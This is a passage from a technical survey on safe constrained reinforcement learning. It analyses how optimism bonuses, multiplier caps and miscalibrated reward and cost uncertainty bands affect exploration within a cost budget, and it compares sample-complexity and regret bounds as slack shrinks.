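With a hard constraint, the agent can choose only among policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. In the example with a slack of 0.3 and $\sigma=0.1$, the uncertain policy has a pessimistic cost of 0.7, so the agent can run it in at most 75% of episodes, however large the bonus is.

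A multiplier enforces the same limit only if it can rise far enough. Many algorithms cap it, and Vaswani and colleagues set the cap at twice their bound on $\lambda^*$. Suppose the cap in the example is 2.5, which is above the bound of 2, and the designer uses the worst-case formula for bandits, which gives a bonus of 5 radii. At the cap, the uncertain policy scores $1.3-2.5\times0.1=1.05$, while the known policy scores $0.2+2.5\times0.3=0.95$. The agent therefore runs the uncertain policy in every episode, even though that policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget. A designer who enlarges the bonus must also raise the cap, in this case to at least 2.75.

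Even without a cap, the multiplier takes time to rise. With a step size of 0.1 and an excess of 0.1, each update raises it by 0.01, so it takes 175 updates to rise from 1 to 2.75. Until then, the agent keeps running the uncertain policy.

Liu, Li and Yang limit the effect of the bonus by capping optimistic reward estimates at $H$, the largest possible total. A similar cap stopped the learner from exploring in the bandit example because the capped bonus could not outweigh the cost penalty. Their agent has no such penalty because its cost estimates are optimistic, so the cap does not cause the same problem.

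### When reward and cost are uncertain in different places

With separate uncertainties $\sigma_r$ for reward and $\sigma_c$ for cost, the combined term is $\alpha_r\sigma_r-\lambda\alpha_c\sigma_c$. For example, a robot can use two corridors, each with an estimated reward of 0.8 and an estimated cost of 0.6, again equal to the whole budget. The robot has never used the east corridor. It has driven through the west corridor many times at night, so it has data on how many deliveries that route allows, but not on how many people it would meet there by day.

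The robot also knows a cautious route with a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0.3, and an ordinary route that earns 0.7 within the budget. With $\alpha_r=3$ and $\alpha_c=1$, it evaluates the corridors as follows.

| Corridor | $\sigma_r$ | $\sigma_c$ | Permitted share, mixed with the cautious route | Optimistic reward of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.1 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.875 |
| West | 0 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.65 |

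The robot explores the east corridor but never the west one, because the west mixture looks worse than the ordinary route. A larger $\alpha_r$ would not help, just as it did not help in the bandit case where the learner already knew the reward. If the east corridor turns out to be too dangerous, the robot goes back to the ordinary route and earns 0.7 indefinitely, even if it could have safely earned 0.8 in the west corridor.

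A designer can correct this by basing part of the reward bonus on cost uncertainty. A bonus of $3\sigma_c$ would raise the value of the west mixture to 0.875 as well. OptPess-LP's single radius has the same effect. ActSafe's expansion phase, which maximises total uncertainty and ignores reward, would also give the robot a reason to visit the west corridor.

Reward and cost uncertainty can differ even when the agent learns both from the same visits. Liu, Li and Yang calculate the bonus for a quantity $g$, which is either reward or cost, as

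$$b_g=c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_g)\,L}{N}}+c_2\,\frac{HL}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits, $L$ is a logarithmic term, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_g)$ measures how much the estimated future total varies across the possible next states. Suppose a door leads to an empty room or a crowded one with equal probability. The estimated number of future deliveries is the same for both rooms, but the estimated number of future collisions is zero for the empty room and one for the crowded room. The variance is therefore zero for reward and 0.25 for cost, so the reward bonus shrinks like $1/N$ while the cost term shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt N$.

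An agent that added this cost term as a penalty would eventually avoid the door, because the penalty would outweigh the reward bonus at any fixed positive $\lambda$. Liu, Li and Yang subtract the term from the cost, so their agent doesn't have this problem. A pessimistic agent would need a reward bonus that also depended on the variance of future costs.

Separate critics can produce the opposite mismatch. If every cost critic fails to predict the same rare hazard, $\sigma_c$ is close to zero while $\sigma_r$ may still be large. Optimism about reward can then draw the agent to unfamiliar states, with almost no penalty for uncertainty about their cost.

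### Error bands of the wrong width

The effect of a miscalibrated band depends on whether it is too narrow or too wide. In the example with a slack of 0.3, suppose the correct band has a radius of 0.1 and the agent uses a band $k$ times as wide. The permitted share of the uncertain policy is then $0.3/(0.3+0.1k)$. The cost column below is calculated for a policy whose true cost is 0.7, the top of the correct band, and the reward column for a true reward of 0.8.

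| Band width $k$ | Permitted share | Expected cost (budget 0.6) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.39 | 0.34 |

A band half the correct width lets the agent exceed the budget by about 7%. A band ten times too wide is safe, but the agent earns about half as much reward and collects less than a third as much data per episode on the policy it needs to study.

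A band twice as wide also needs four times as much data to shrink to a given width. Doubling OptPess-LP's radii would extend its initial period in the ring from at least 234,000 episodes to at least 936,000. Doubling the width of the reward band likewise makes the agent keep testing an inferior route about four times as long before rejecting it.

A wide cost band around a policy can stop the safe set from ever expanding if the agent cannot mix policies and has no other source of data about that policy. The policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, so the agent never runs it and the band never narrows.

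The point at which the agent switches from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it depends on $\alpha_r/\alpha_c$, so it moves only if the two bands are wrong by different factors. With $\alpha_r=3$, $\alpha_c=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the coefficient is 1. If the reward critics' estimates are too similar, making the reward band half as wide as it should be, the coefficient falls to $-0.5$. If an engineer doubles the width of only the cost band to make the agent safer, it falls to $-1$, and the change can also stop exploration.

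Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. A cost band that is too narrow tends to cause overruns, and one that is too wide leaves part of the budget unused. A reward band that is too narrow may leave no evidence, because the agent never runs the policy it has undervalued.

Young's 2026 proof about ensembles gives reason to doubt the uncertainty bands that neural networks produce, as do COX-Q's early overruns in the navigation tasks, reported the same year. Li and colleagues suggest adding a world model or reachability analysis when the critics are unreliable. Reachability analysis identifies the states from which a system can still avoid failure.

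These findings do not show how often a cost band contains the true cost during training. Measuring that would mean running each policy many times in a simulator and comparing its average cost with the band. The test should use policies that the agent selected, because the agent tends to select policies whose cost it underestimates.

### Whether small slack has to be expensive

Vaswani and colleagues asked how much data a learner needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe reward. Their learner has a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action, so it cannot cause harm while learning. If the final policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, the amount of data does not depend on the slack $\zeta$. If the final policy must stay within the budget, the amount grows like $1/\zeta^2$, and they proved that no algorithm can do better in the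 worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

An example with two arms shows why the learner needs more data when $\zeta$ is small. One arm earns $H$ and exceeds the budget by $\zeta$, while the other, cautious arm earns nothing and costs $\zeta$ less than the budget. The best safe policy plays each arm half the time. Suppose $H=10$, $\zeta=0.5$, and the learner overestimates the cost of the cautious arm by 0.1. To meet the budget, it plays that arm 56% of the time, and its reward falls from 5 to 4.4. With $\zeta=0.25$, the same error makes it play the cautious arm 62.5% of the time, and its reward falls to 3.75. To limit the loss to $\varepsilon$, the learner has to estimate cost to within about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, which takes data proportional to $H^2/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$.

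Liu, Li and Yang obtain the corresponding result for a learner that must collect its data online, in episodes of $H$ steps. They show that lowering the budget by $\Delta$ reduces the achievable reward by at most $\Delta H/\zeta$ per episode. For $H=100$, $\zeta=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, they lower the budget by 0.025 when the final policy must be strictly safe and raise it by 0.5 when small violations are acceptable. The strict margin is 20 times smaller, so it requires about 400 times as much data.

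The lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies to online learning, because anyone with a simulator could run an online algorithm in it. If an online algorithm beat the bound, running it in the simulator would beat the bound too.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies tasks that continue indefinitely, where reward and cost are long-run averages. The amount of data needed depends on $h$, which bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost beyond those averages, and on $B$, which bounds the time before the system settles into recurring states.

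| Work | Setting | Data for a strictly safe final policy | Data if small violations are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | discounted, simulator | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Liu, Li and Yang | episodes, online | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
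| Wei and colleagues | long-run average, simulator | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |

The table omits logarithmic factors. The algorithms achieve these rates, although Wei and colleagues also assume a condition on the variance of future totals. Lower bounds match all three strict rates, but the part of Wei and colleagues' lower bound that involves $B$ applies only to learners that sample every state and action equally often.

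None of these results requires the learner to be safe while it learns. Liu, Li and Yang's final policy is a random mixture of all the policies from training, so it can meet the budget on average even if some of them exceed it. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead requires every episode's policy to be safe.

A small change to the two-arm example gives a lower bound for this stricter requirement. Suppose the first arm earns 1 and the second earns 0, and the learner knows everything except the first arm's cost, which is either $d+\zeta$ or $d+\zeta+e$. The second arm is the known safe action, with slack $\zeta$. If $e=1/(2\sqrt K)$ and each observed cost has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, then $K$ observations are too few to tell the two cases apart reliably.

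To be safe in both cases, the learner can play the first arm with probability at most $\zeta/(2\zeta+e)$, even though 1/2 would be safe in the lower-cost case. When $K$ is large compared with $1/\zeta^2$, the learner loses about $e/(4\zeta)$ per round in the lower-cost case, or $\sqrt K/(8\zeta)$ in total. The upper bound of Pacchiano and colleagues depends on $K$ and slack in the same way. So in the worst case, small slack increases regret throughout learning. Their lower bound left open whether this happens.

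*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a regret bound for larger problems in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. It describes the factor of one over the slack as probably necessary, since all the earlier bounds contain it, but leaves a formal lower bound to later work. The two-arm argument should also apply to these problems, because an unknown cost can be represented as an unknown probability of moving to a costly state. However, the argument does not determine how regret must grow with the number of features or the length of an episode.

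In the two-arm example, the known safe action has the most slack of any policy. In other problems, the known safe policy often has less slack than the maximum, so $d-c_0$ is smaller than $\zeta$. A learner that finds a policy with more slack can use it as its new fallback, and the known policy's small slack may then matter only at the beginning.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (October 2026) includes a search of this kind for a safe baseline. During the search, the algorithm uses pessimistic cost estimates to decide how much to mix each exploration policy with the initial baseline, so that every episode meets all the constraints with high probability. The analysis bounds the numbers of exploration episodes and extra baseline episodes by summing the gaps between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the safety margin.
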